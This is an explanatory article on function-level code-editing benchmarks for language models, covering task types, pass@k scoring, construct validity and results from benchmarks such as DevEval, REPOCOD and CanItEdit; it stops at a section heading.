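# Function-level code editing as a test of language models: how well it represents developers' work and what it shows about coding ability

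## What a function-level edit is and what its score is meant to show

A function-level edit is a programming task in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants) writes or changes one named function in a software project and leaves the rest alone. Researchers collect these tasks, often several hundred at a time, into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Usually, the model's function is put into the project, and the task counts as solved if all the project's automated tests pass. Benchmark designers describe these tasks as realistic because developers often change a single function in existing code. Treating the percentage of solved tasks as a measure of how well a model can program requires several assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

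### The parts of a software project

A function is a named piece of code that does one job. When another part of the program calls it, control passes to the function, which runs and returns a value, as the University of Vermont's *Introduction to functions* explains. The caller doesn't need to know how the function works inside, so a benchmark designer can give a model one function to edit and keep everything around it fixed.

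A repository stores a project's code, its other files and the revision history of each file, according to GitHub's *Repositories documentation*. Benchmark builders rely heavily on the history because it lets them recover a function as it was before and after a developer's change. Many projects also have a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run parts of the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

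*Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) writes a repository as R = (F, T, G). F is the set of functions, each with a signature (its name and inputs), a body and some documentation. F can also include classes, which bundle functions and data. T is the set of tests, each of which takes the whole repository and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. G is the call graph, which has an arrow from one function to another wherever the first calls the second. A function-level task replaces one member of F and leaves the others unchanged. The tests still run on the whole of R, so a change to one function can change the result of a test written for another.

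In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) write an edit as M(c, I) → c′, where the model M receives the old code c and an instruction I and produces the new code c′.

### An example: parsing durations

Suppose a project has a function that converts strings such as "90s" into a number of seconds. It looks up the unit in a table that other parts of the project also use.

```python
UNITS = {"s": 1, "m": 60, "h": 3600, "d": 86400}

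def parse_duration(text):
    """Return the number of seconds in a duration such as "90s"."""
    number, unit = text[:-1], text[-1:]
    if not number.isdigit() or unit not in UNITS:
        raise ValueError(text)
    return int(number) * UNITS[unit]
```

Three parts of the project call this function. A scheduler waits "90s" between jobs. A backup cleaner deletes files older than "7d". A network client reads its time limit from a settings file, where some users have written "auto". When the function receives "auto", it raises a ValueError, Python's usual error for unusable input, and the client defaults to 30 seconds.

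A developer now wants "1h30m" to work as well. Here is a correct edit:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    """Return the seconds in a duration such as "90s" or "1h30m"."""
    total, number = 0, ""
    for char in text:
        if char.isdigit():
            number += char
        elif number and char in UNITS:
            total += int(number) * UNITS[char]
            number = ""
        else:
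            raise ValueError(text)
    if number or not text:
        raise ValueError(text)
    return total
```

The loop collects digits until it reaches a letter, looks the letter up in the shared table and adds the result to the total. "1h30m" comes out as 5,400 seconds, the old durations still give the same numbers, and "auto" still raises the error the network client depends on.

Another answer is shorter and looks just as sensible:

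```python
def parse_duration(text):
    total = 0
    for unit, size in (("h", 3600), ("m", 60), ("s", 1)):
        if unit in text:
            number, text = text.split(unit, 1)
            total += int(number) * size
    return total
```

It also returns 5,400 for "1h30m", but it hardcodes the units instead of using the shared table, and it leaves out days. It therefore returns 0 for "7d", and the backup cleaner deletes every backup because they are all older than zero seconds.

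It takes two kinds of test to tell these edits apart:

```python
def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400

def test_backups_from_last_week():
    assert oldest_to_keep(now=1_000_000, keep="7d") == 395_200
```

The function `oldest_to_keep` belongs to the backup cleaner and subtracts the parsed duration from the current time.

| Test | Old code | Correct edit | Faulty edit |
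|---|---|---|---|
| "1h30m" gives 5,400 | fails | passes | passes |
| Backup cleaner keeps the last seven days | passes | passes | fails |

Benchmark builders use two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails before a change and passes after it, which shows that the change added the new behaviour. A pass-to-pass test should pass both times, and it guards against a regression, the loss of behaviour that worked before. *StatePortal* (2026) describes it as a check that a patch has not succeeded "by breaking something else". *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) finds both kinds by running the test suite before and after a developer's real change and comparing the logs. It excludes any task without a fail-to-pass test, because the logs would not show that the change had solved the problem.

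The faulty edit also returns 0 for "auto", which gives the network client a time limit of zero seconds. If somebody added days to the hand-written list, both tests would pass, but the client would still be broken.

### Writing again, changing and repairing

Benchmarks give a model a single function in three conditions, and all three are called code editing or something similar.

In a removed-function task, the designers delete the body of a working function and the model must rewrite it from the signature and description. With the duration parser, the model would see the name and the line about "90s" and would have to write the rest. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), for example, the model works inside an existing Python project and can read and search its files, but submits only the missing function, which then overwrites the target in the original file. Hariharan and colleagues' "remove mode" is similar.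 They name the deleted function, and the model may modify nothing else.

An instructed edit starts from code that works and a request in ordinary language to make it do something different, as with "1h30m" above. Cassano and colleagues wrote such tasks by hand, while *EDIT-Bench* (2025) draws on requests from real use. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, took theirs from pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit to a project for approval. They split each pull request into separate function updates and gave the model a description of the change, the new signature, the functions that the target calls, and the rest of the developer's change with the target's own part cut out. (The old code in their study is itself a model's rewrite of the developer's function, because they wanted to know whether models edit each other's code differently from their own.)

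In a repair task, the function contains a known fault. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) creates 400 such tasks by adding one or two errors to correct solutions from an earlier benchmark, for instance by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", or a mean with a median. HumanEvalFix, an older set that *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) uses for comparison, pairs a faulty snippet with an instruction to fix it. Hariharan and colleagues also have a repair version, but in theirs the model is told only which tests fail and must find the faulty function itself. This adds localisation, which means finding the files and functions that have to change, so the task is not strictly a function-level edit.

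What a pass can show depends on the kind of task, and a model could be good at one kind and middling at another. For a removed function, the right answer and its tests existed before the benchmark, and the answer is often in a public repository. An instructed edit adds behaviour that the old code lacks, so somebody must have written new tests. In a planted-fault task, the right answer may differ from the old code by a single character, and most of the work is reading the code.

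### What the score counts

The standard way of scoring comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. They ran tests on the model's code instead of comparing it with a reference answer, because many different programs do the same thing. A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so they drew n answers to each problem, counted the c answers that passed every test, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would pass:

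pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers fail. When k = 1, the fraction is (n − c)/n and the whole expression simplifies to c/n. If three out of ten answers pass, pass@1 is 0.3. For the same ten answers, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

When the model gives one answer to each task, pass@1 is the share of tasks solved, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026) gives it in that form. There is no partial credit, so an edit that fails one test in fifty counts the same as an edit that does not run.

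The jump from 0.3 to 0.92 shows why scores from different studies need careful comparison, since the number of attempts varies. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* reports pass@1 for one editing benchmark and pass@2 for another. Hariharan and colleagues by default let a model use its tools 16 times and submit four solutions, so their success rates are not pass@1 in the usual sense.

However many attempts a model gets, its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Hariharan and colleagues call passing all the tests a proxy for the project still working as it did before. A claim about coding ability adds another proxy, because it uses a few hundred repaired or rewritten functions to represent programming as a whole.

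### Construct validity

Psychologists have long studied qualities, such as intelligence and personality, that can't be measured directly the way height can. These are called constructs, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts the capabilities of language models among them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. For benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

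There are several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The definitions below follow *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026), and Bean and colleagues use much the same ones.

- Face validity: the test looks like a plausible measure of the ability.
- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important sides of the ability.
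- Convergent validity: scores rise and fall together with scores on other tests of the same ability. (Its partner, discriminant validity, requires that they do so less with tests of other abilities.)
- Predictive validity: scores forecast results that the ability ought to affect, such as how a model does in later work.

Function-level benchmarks built from real projects have considerable face validity. A developer will recognise the duration parser as the kind of work they do. But a test can look realistic and still omit most of what it is supposed to measure, and inspecting the tasks does not show whether the scores predict anything.

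### From a score to an ability: five premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score by itself supports conclusions only about performance on data like the benchmark's own. Any larger conclusion requires further assumptions, so they recommend stating them, looking for evidence for and against each one, and limiting the conclusion to what that evidence supports. Drawing a larger conclusion from a score on function-level edits requires five premises.

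1. Frequency: edits to single functions are a large part of developers' everyday work.
2. Likeness: the benchmark's tasks resemble those everyday edits.
3. Correctness: passing the tests shows that the edit is right.
4. Skill: the model passes because of its ability, and not because it recalls the answer from its training data.
5. Extension: success on these tasks carries over to other programming work.

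Four of the five have close counterparts in Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme. Skill corresponds to their condition that the test data be independent of the model, Correctness to the condition that the scoring rule reflect real performance, Likeness to the condition that the data represent the task, and Extension to the step from one benchmark to others. Frequency, the fifth, affects only how much the ability to edit functions is worth to professional developers, not whether a model has it.

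A benchmark can misrepresent developers' everyday work even when every task comes from a real project, because its builders have to filter the tasks. Zhong and colleagues considered only functions of 20 to 200 lines in pull requests that touched at most five files. They collected 8,235 changed functions from 356 repositories and could gather usable tests for 2,458 of them. The remaining tasks are edits to well-tested code of moderate length, which may well differ from everyday edits.

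Correctness is uncertain in the "auto" setting because an edit can pass every test in the project and still break a caller. Skill is most in doubt for removed functions, since the model may have read their original text in training. The boldest claims concern Extension. Zhong and colleagues make a modest one: they believe their setup can generalise to changes across several files, since each such change consists of many function edits, but they leave this for future work. A sceptic would reply that knowing which functions to change, and keeping the changes consistent, is a separate job from making each change.

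Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from educational testing between the steps of such an argument and the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to bring the conclusion down. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that steps which are each sound may still not connect. For example, one study might show that developers frequently change single functions, and another that a model correctly rewrites 80% of deleted functions. The findings could both be correct, and both could be described as "function-level editing", even though the developers were changing what existing code does and the model was restoring deleted code. The evidence for Frequency and the evidence for Skill would then concern different activities, and Likeness would have to supply a connection that neither study had tested.

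### Who relies on the conclusion

A developer choosing a coding tool wants to know how well it will work on their own projects. If the tool is to make small changes on request, Extension hardly matters. Likeness and Correctness matter a great deal, and so does Skill when the code is private, because a model cannot have memorised a function it has never seen. Frequency then concerns how much of this one developer's working week involves such changes. Even if all of these hold, the developer may not get the benchmark result. Microsoft (2026) advises developers that the same model gives different results depending on the harness, the software that feeds it instructions and files, and that most benchmark harnesses are minimal. Practitioners seem to have reached a similar view independently. In interviews with 19 of them, *More than Marketing?* (2024) found that people were comfortable using benchmarks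 to compare models, but that those in product and policy work often found them insufficient for deciding what to use, and turned to internal benchmarks or other kinds of evaluation.

A laboratory that reports a new model usually claims that it codes better than the last one, which is easier to support than a claim about its absolute level of ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka show why with ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Flaws that affect all models equally can therefore leave a comparison valid. The comparison does not depend on Frequency, but it still depends on Skill, since a newer model may have seen more of the answers than an older one. Laboratories now make these comparisons mostly on larger tasks. Berndt and colleagues list nine coding benchmarks from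 the release reports of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and none of the nine, as they describe them, confines the model to a single named function.

Evaluators who judge what a model is capable of, for instance to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, rely most on Skill and Extension. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. How often developers edit single functions doesn't matter for that purpose. The evaluator needs to know whether a model that can fix the duration parser could also complete a long engineering task without being told which function to change.

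## Algorithmic puzzles and functions that depend on a project

HumanEval, the set of hand-written problems from Chen and colleagues, consists of algorithmic puzzles, which a model can solve without code from anywhere else. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead built benchmarks from functions in real repositories, because they thought puzzle scores were a poor guide to how models would do in a working codebase. Most of these benchmarks use removed-function tasks, in which the model has to restore a deleted function and deal with other people's code. But developers rarely restore deleted functions, and the way designers collect and describe these tasks affects the scores a good deal.

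### Puzzles without a project

In one HumanEval problem, the model has to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Two short loops are enough. Competitive programming problems are harder puzzles of the same kind. Contestants get a precise statement and a few sample inputs, and most of the difficulty is in finding an algorithm that works and runs fast enough. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark made from contest problems, keeps adding newly published ones because they are less likely to be in models' training data.

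Models have little left to gain on HumanEval. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4's score as 80% in one place and 88.4% in another. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *REPOST*, measured 79% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

*TDD-Agent* reports results from August 2026 for three mid-range models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. With a plain request, GPT-5-mini solved 53% of the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 45% and Qwen3-Coder-30B 40%. When prompted to write tests before the program, they solved 70%, 68% and 45%. Stronger models already existed, so these scores are a lower bound on what models could do with contest problems in late 2026.

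### The duration parser as a puzzle

The duration parser from the previous section could appear in a puzzle collection like this:

> Write a function `parse_duration(text)`. The text consists of one or more whole numbers, each followed by s, m, h or d, for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Return the total number of seconds. Raise a ValueError for any other text. For example, "1h30m" gives 5400.

The loop is the same as before and no easier to write, but the surrounding project is gone. There is no shared table of units for the model to find and decide whether to use. The puzzle's writer has already put the requirements in the statement, whereas a developer would have to find them by reading the project's code. The faulty edit, which left out days, would contradict a sentence in the statement. In the project, the only signs that days matter are one entry in the table and a backup cleaner in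 another file. The statement also includes the requirement to raise a ValueError. In the project, a developer has to notice that the old code raises one and that the network client depends on it.

### What a project adds

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, sort functions into six levels according to what they need in order to run.

| Level | What the function needs | Python example |
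|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Features built into the language | `min()` |
| Standard library | Modules that come with the language | `os` |
| Public library | Packages that somebody has to install | `requests` |
| Class | Other code in the same class | `self.x` |
| File | Other code in the same file | a shared constant |
| Project | Code in the project's other files | a helper function |

Yu and colleagues call a function standalone if it needs nothing beyond the standard library. The duration parser is at the file level because it uses a table of units defined elsewhere in the same file.

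*CoderEval* examined the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub, and found that more than 70% of the functions were not standalone. Li and colleagues found 73% in a sample of over a million functions from 500 Python repositories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues count a function as standalone even if it uses public libraries. *CoderEval* defines dependence more broadly, and using its definition could only raise their share. Both studies therefore support the claim that most functions depend on something outside themselves. They don't show that most functions are hard to write without seeing the project, because even a method that just returns `self.name` counts as dependent.

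Li and colleagues give the example of `namespace`, a method in an email library that finds out how a mail server arranges its folders. It sends a command through another method of its class, reads a setting of that class, returns a type defined in the same file, and calls two helpers from other files to parse the reply and decode the text. Writing it takes no clever idea, and a programmer who knew the library could do it in a few minutes, but someone new to the library would spend most of the time looking for the helpers.

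Models that can't see a project's helpers sometimes guess their names. Without any project code, GPT-4 named about 17% of the dependencies that the original functions used. Li and colleagues attribute this to easy inferences from the description and to predictable names, such as `send_request` for a function that sends a request. Some of the correct names could also come from memorization of the repository. In one failed case, the model guessed wrong and called `create_connection`, which did not exist, although the code it had been given included a working `connect` function.

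A model that can see a helper function may still use it incorrectly. *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) found that even GPT-4 passed the wrong inputs to complicated functions or expected the wrong outputs from them. Models also tended to reimplement functionality that the project already had. The duplicate code may pass the tests, but it leaves developers with two copies to maintain.

Some requirements come from how the rest of the project uses a function. *TENET* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true classes. A model wrote a version that assumed at least two columns of probabilities, one for each class. This was a sensible reading of the description, but scikit-learn also allows a single column when there are two classes, so that 0.9 can stand for the pair 0.1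 and 0.9. The model's version failed on such inputs. According to the paper, the model could not have inferred this requirement from the description and the surrounding code. It wrote a correct version after seeing a test that used a single column.

Projects also have conventions that don't change what the code returns. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) counts an answer as a joint success only if it passes the functional tests and every applicable check of the project's norms. Three models achieved this on four, three and one of 121 tasks without extra guidance, and on ten, six and two with the norms spelled out.

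### How to build a removed-function benchmark

The procedure is much the same everywhere. These are the steps, with numbers from *DevEval*:

1. **Collect functions.** Li and colleagues downloaded 500 projects from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and extracted 590,365 functions after dropping trivial ones.
2. **Keep the ones that tests cover.** They searched each project for tests that call the function, installed the project and ran them. The tests had to pass with the original code and fail with wrong code. Only 3,764 functions survived, about one in 157.
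3. **Delete the body and keep the signature and description.** The description is usually a docstring, the short text that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Li and colleagues found many such comments too vague, so 13 developers wrote new ones.
4. **Supply context.** An average repository in their sample had 1.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), about nine times what GPT-4 could take in. The designers therefore have to select something, such as the rest of the file, or let the model search for itself.
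5. **Insert the answer and run the tests.** The new function goes where the old one was.

After a final selection, *DevEval* had 1,825 functions from 115 repositories.

Few functions have usable tests, so two groups had a language model write them. Their method, equivalence testing, uses the deleted function as the answer key. The test-writing model only has to think of inputs, and the harness runs both the old and the new function on each one. For the duration parser, it could look like this:

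```python
def outcome(function, text):
    try:
        return function(text)
    except ValueError:
        return "ValueError"

def test_same_as_original():
    for text in ("90s", "7d", "auto"):
        assert outcome(parse_duration, text) == outcome(original, text)
```

The faulty edit fails here on "7d", because the original returns 604,800 and the edit returns 0. It also fails on "auto". Jain and colleagues found this approach easier than writing ordinary tests, which require the model to predict the correct outputs. For functions that depend only on their own file, 52% of the generated equivalence tests were valid, compared with 35% of the ordinary tests.

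In *R2E*, Jain and colleagues install each repository in full, which often fails. Xie and colleagues avoid this by copying the function and the project code it depends on into a separate script. GPT-4o assembles the script and writes stand-ins for any outside services, so the script doesn't need a real database or network connection. The model being tested still reads the original repository, and the script is used only for grading. From the same repositories, the *R2E* method produced 744 usable functions, while Xie and colleagues' method produced 7,415.

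Testing a function in isolation can miss effects on the rest of the project. For the duration parser, the separate script would contain the parser and its table of units but not the backup cleaner, so no test could show that the backups survive. Comparing the edited function with the original partly makes up for this, because it catches any difference in behaviour on the chosen inputs, including differences that no caller would care about. However, the comparison works only when the goal is to restore the old behaviour. If somebody added "1h30m" to the inputs, the correct edit from the previous section would fail, because the old function raises an error on that input.

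### The early scores

REPOCOD was the hardest of these benchmarks for early models. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built it from 11 popular Python projects in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, and none of the ten models they tested reached 30%. GPT-4o has the highest score, 27.35%, on the leaderboard in Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*.

| Benchmark | Built by | Functions | Tests | Best early pass@1 |
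|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | Yu and colleagues | 230 Python, 230 Java | The projects' own, with additions by hand | ChatGPT, 35% (Java) |
| DevEval | Li and colleagues | 1,825 | The projects' own | GPT-4, 53–54% |
| R2E-Eval1 | Jain and colleagues | 246 | Generated | GPT-4, about 50% |
| RepoST-Eval | Xie and colleagues | 296 | Generated | GPT-4o, 40% |
| REPOCOD | Liang and colleagues | 980 | The projects' own | GPT-4o, 27% |

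Researchers have used these numbers to argue that models are much worse at real code than at puzzles. Li and colleagues compare GPT-4's 80% on HumanEval with 53.04% on their own set (their results table has 53.81%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sets differ in subject matter, length and wording as well as in whether the functions depend on a project.

Their other experiment is more informative because it holds the functions fixed and varies what the model sees. GPT-4 solved 17% of *DevEval* from the description and signature alone, 48% when it also saw the code above the missing function, and 54% with the code above and below. For functions that depend on the project, seeing the local file raised its score from 11% to 54.5%, slightly above its score on the whole set. With the file, the dependent functions were no harder for GPT-4 than the standalone ones, so most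 of their difficulty had come from missing information. This makes sense because about 70% of the dependencies were in the same file.

The gap that Yu and colleagues report has a similar explanation. ChatGPT solved 65% of the standalone Java functions and 20% of the others, which required it to call code that wasn't in its prompt. The prompt contained only the function's description, name and signature.

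Results on REPOCOD also suggest that dependence on other code doesn't fully explain low scores. Only 50.8% of its functions need code from elsewhere in the repository, fewer than in *DevEval*, yet models score lower. Its functions are complex, come from large projects and each have 314 developer-written tests, so a solution can fail in many ways. Liang and colleagues also found that retrieval, which searches the repository for relevant code and adds it to the prompt, worked better than supplying exactly the code that the original function depended on. Other code can show the project's conventions as well as what is available to use.

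### What happened to the scores by 2026

All twelve models on Purdue University's leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier, so its 27% understates the current state of the art. In *ProjAgent*, Chen, Imani and Ahmed (2026) reached 41.14% on REPOCOD with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small model from 2024. They split the missing function into steps, searched the repository for functions that take similar steps, and checked the answer for calls to code that doesn't exist. Much of the improvement since GPT-4o's entry therefore came from better searching and checking, not from a newer model.

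Hu and colleagues had already reported 69.08% in 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4. But their system receives up to three of the project's tests and may revise its answer until those tests pass, so the result is not comparable with the leaderboard. Even a single test can reveal a lot about the required code, as the scikit-learn example shows.

*TDD-Agent* keeps the project's tests hidden. It uses RepoEval, a similar set of 455 functions from eight Python repositories. It compares a model given only the code above the gap with the same model working as an agent that can search files and write and run its own tests.

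| Model | Contest puzzles | Project functions, current file only | Project functions, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 45% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 39% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45% | 33% | 59% |

DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 39% to 91% on the same functions. Retrieval alone raised it only to 51%, while a simple agent with a command line reached 84%. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a newer benchmark with 2,324 function-level tasks in several languages, found that the three retrieval methods it tested did not help consistently, even though they used 3.5 to 10.4 times as many tokens as a direct request. Letting the model explore the project itself seems to help much more than retrieving context for it.

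A score of 91% leaves little room for stronger models to improve on it, and some of the remaining tasks may not be fairly solvable. Xie and colleagues gave 27 of their functions to nine computer science students, who solved 81.5% of them. Some failures came from unfamiliar libraries, but in other cases the students couldn't fully tell what the function was meant to do.

### How realistic is it to rewrite a deleted function?

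Li and colleagues write that their task simulates how developers code in a working repository. It does so in one important respect, since the model must fit its code to the existing code, but the situation is otherwise unusual.

The function used to exist, and the project has grown around it. Callers use it, other functions assume its behaviour, and the signature is already settled. With the duration parser deleted, a model could open the backup cleaner, see "7d" and conclude that days matter. The developer who first wrote the parser may have had no backup cleaner to look at. Hu and colleagues even give their agent a tool that finds places where the project uses the missing function. Such clues probably explain part of GPT-4's gain from 48% to 54% when it could see the code below the gap. (The same clues exist when a developer rewrites an old function, so the setting is less strange for that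 kind of work than for new code.)

The description is a bigger problem because in these benchmarks it usually comes from a person or model who has read the finished function, whereas in ordinary work somebody says what they want before the code exists. The developers who worked on *DevEval* spent about 674 hours writing the descriptions, which were more than twice as long as those in *CoderEval*. In *R2E*, a model rewrote the docstrings after being given the tests and recorded outputs.

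Xie and colleagues measured how much the docstring affects a model's score. On functions that had docstrings, GPT-4o scored 40% with the docstring removed, 42% with the original, and 61% with one that GPT-4o had written after reading the function and its dependencies. The rewritten docstring raised the score by 19 percentage points over the original, while the best and worst of the twelve models they tested differed by only 14. Who writes the description can therefore matter more than which model is used, at least among the models of that time.

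It isn't clear whether short or long descriptions are more realistic. Developers do write short docstrings, but mainly for people who will call the function, and someone asked to write a function from one could normally ask questions. A long description avoids impossible tasks but gives away decisions that a developer would have had to make.

The way *DevEval* selected its functions may also make them unrepresentative. More than 99% of the candidates were removed for lack of usable tests, and the functions that remained could be more important, tidier, or simply easier to test than the rest. The designers then picked the final sample to match the 500 repositories closely in the share of dependent functions and the number of dependencies, but this can't correct for the earlier step or show how the tested functions differ from the others.

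Other designers filtered out difficult functions. Yu and colleagues excluded functions with ten or more references to outside code, because they considered a function too hard for every model unsuitable for a benchmark. That may have been practical in 2023, but it ties the test to the weaknesses of that year's models. Jain and colleagues removed functions with peculiar corner cases that a simple docstring couldn't describe, a rule that might well have excluded the scikit-learn function. They also left out code that needs graphics processors or cloud services, as did Xie and colleagues. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they favour code that is easy to describe and run.

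Testing models on restoring deleted functions saves benchmark designers a lot of work, because nobody has to write the answers and a computer can grade thousands of attempts without supervision. Xie and colleagues' pipeline is fully automatic, and they can run it again on new repositories when models may have learned the old ones. Restoring deleted functions is a reasonable way to compare how well models find and use existing code. It is much weaker evidence about developers' everyday edits, even in the benchmarks with the most careful sampling.

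### Invention and reading

Algorithmic puzzles can be harder for language models than functions from real projects. Yu and colleagues tested two small models in Java that did better on *CoderEval* than on HumanEval. CodeGen scored 14% on CoderEval and 6% on HumanEval, while PanGu-Coder scored 25% and 8%. ChatGPT was slightly better on HumanEval, at 38% against 35%. Yu and colleagues explain that the HumanEval problems are more algorithmic, while many standalone functions in real projects do simple things such as converting a number to text.

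The results in *TDD-Agent* are similar, with newer models. GPT-5-mini is two points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 on contest puzzles but 13 points behind it on project functions when both work as agents. This seems to be partly because DeepSeek reads more. With the same simple agent, it read about 390,000 tokens per function, while GPT-5-mini read about 116,000. In the full system, DeepSeek also tended to keep checking its code after it had passed its own tests, while GPT-5-mini more often stopped. Memory of the original repositories could have helped too, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

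Different kinds of help also improved results on the two kinds of task. Prompting GPT-5-mini to reason step by step before coding raised its LiveCodeBench score from 53% to 67%. Jain and colleagues tried a similar prompt with GPT-4 on project functions, and it made no difference. However, when GPT-4 was given the error messages from failed tests, it repaired a third of its wrong answers within five attempts. The contrast is only suggestive because these are different models from different years, but it is consistent with what the tasks require. A model can find a better algorithm by reasoning longer, but to learn what `_command_and_check` returns, it has to read the function or run it.

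## Edits made on a developer's instruction

To make an instructed edit, a model has to read the existing code, interpret a request that may be only a few words long, and leave the rest of the code unchanged. Restoring a deleted function is easier in one respect, because there is no old version to break.

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed edits into four kinds. The model may misinterpret the request, for example by deleting a function when the developer wanted a log message in it. It may attempt the right change but write faulty code. It may break something that worked, for instance by adding a parameter without a default value, so that existing calls fail. Or it may make the change in one place but not in others that need it, for example by renaming a function without updating the calls to it. The last two can't happen in a puzzle because it has no existing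 code.

Some evidence suggests that editing code is partly a separate skill from writing new code. Cassano and colleagues found that StarCoder, a model trained on commits (recorded changes to code, each with a short message), solved 37% of their editing problems when the instructions were detailed. CodeLlama-Instruct, a model of similar size that was better at writing new code, solved 27%. They also trained a small DeepSeek model on about 46,000 commits, which raised its score from 33% to 48%. Part of that gain probably came from learning to follow instructions, since DeepSeek's own instruction-trained version of the same model scored 41%.

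### Detailed and terse instructions

These scores come from CanItEdit, a set of 105 problems that eight Python programmers wrote by hand. Each problem has the code before the change, the code after it and a hidden test suite. The old code averages 43 lines. A third of the problems call for a correction, a third for an improvement to an existing feature, and a third for a change that meets a new requirement. An automated check confirmed that the tests ran every line of the new code and that at least one of them failed on the old code.

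Every problem has two instructions, which Cassano and colleagues call descriptive and lazy. The descriptive ones average 82 tokens and resemble a careful specification, or a plan that another model has drawn up. The lazy ones average 36 tokens and resemble what users usually type. For the duration parser from the first section, the pair could look like this:

> Descriptive: Change `parse_duration` so that it also accepts several numbers and units in a row, such as "1h30m", and returns the total in seconds. Take the units from `UNITS`, and keep raising a ValueError for any other text.

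> Lazy: Make `parse_duration` work with "1h30m".

The faulty edit, which left out days and returned 0 for "auto", follows the lazy instruction literally but contradicts the descriptive one twice. A careful reader could still make the correct edit from the lazy instruction by looking at the old code, which contains both the table and the error.

On average, models scored 8.7 percentage points higher with descriptive instructions than with less descriptive ones. GPT-4 solved 63% of the problems with the descriptive instructions and 52% with the others, while GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 48% and 43%. These are old models, and newer ones probably infer more from the code. But the comparison is a good one, since the models, problems and tests stayed the same and only the wording of the instructions changed.

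CanItEdit also measures over-editing, which means changing more code than the request calls for. Among the answers that pass, it counts the changed lines that the tests never run. GPT-4's answers had very few such lines. But the measure misses a good deal of over-editing. If a model needlessly rewrites a working loop and the tests run that loop, none of the changed lines count.

### Requests from people at work

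Real requests are often even shorter. Arena, an organisation that ranks models by users' votes, found that edit requests in Copilot Arena, an extension for code editors, had a median length of 34 characters, compared with 38 for the lazy instruction above. The mean was 139 because a few people type or paste far more.

*EDIT-Bench* uses requests like these. Its designers wrote an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and offered people free use of good models in return for data. A user highlights some code, types a request, sees two models' answers and can accept one of them. The designers then narrowed the accepted edits down to a set that they could test:

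| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Edits that 458 users accepted | 2,672 |
| Edits in Python or JavaScript | just over 1,700 |
| After removing near-repeats and trivial or stylistic requests | about 470 |
| Problems with working tests | 109 |

Only about one in 25 accepted edits became a problem in the test. The designers removed requests to add a single parameter or a comment, which are a large part of what people want from such a tool. Most models would get these right, so a model's score should be lower than the success rate users see. In the raw data, users accepted one of the two answers 85% of the time. But accepting an answer doesn't mean the user tested it. Users chose the left-hand answer in 51% of cases and the right-hand one in 35%, so some may have taken the first one that looked all right.

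The extension recorded no tests, so five experienced programmers wrote them, and a second team member reviewed each set. They tried to write tests that would accept any reasonable implementation, and they dropped a problem if they still couldn't tell what the user had wanted. An earlier version, *EditBench*, describes a more automated pipeline in which an AI agent generated the tests and people checked and revised them. But the agent often wrote tests that only searched the source code for particular text, and every model scored 0% when the designers used the agent's tests without human help. The designers ended up using the agent only to install packages and prepare the test environment.

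The core problems contain requests in English, Russian, Chinese, Polish and Spanish. To represent each language equally, the designers had GPT-4o translate every problem into the other four languages, which brought the total to 540.

### Vague requests and the editor's context

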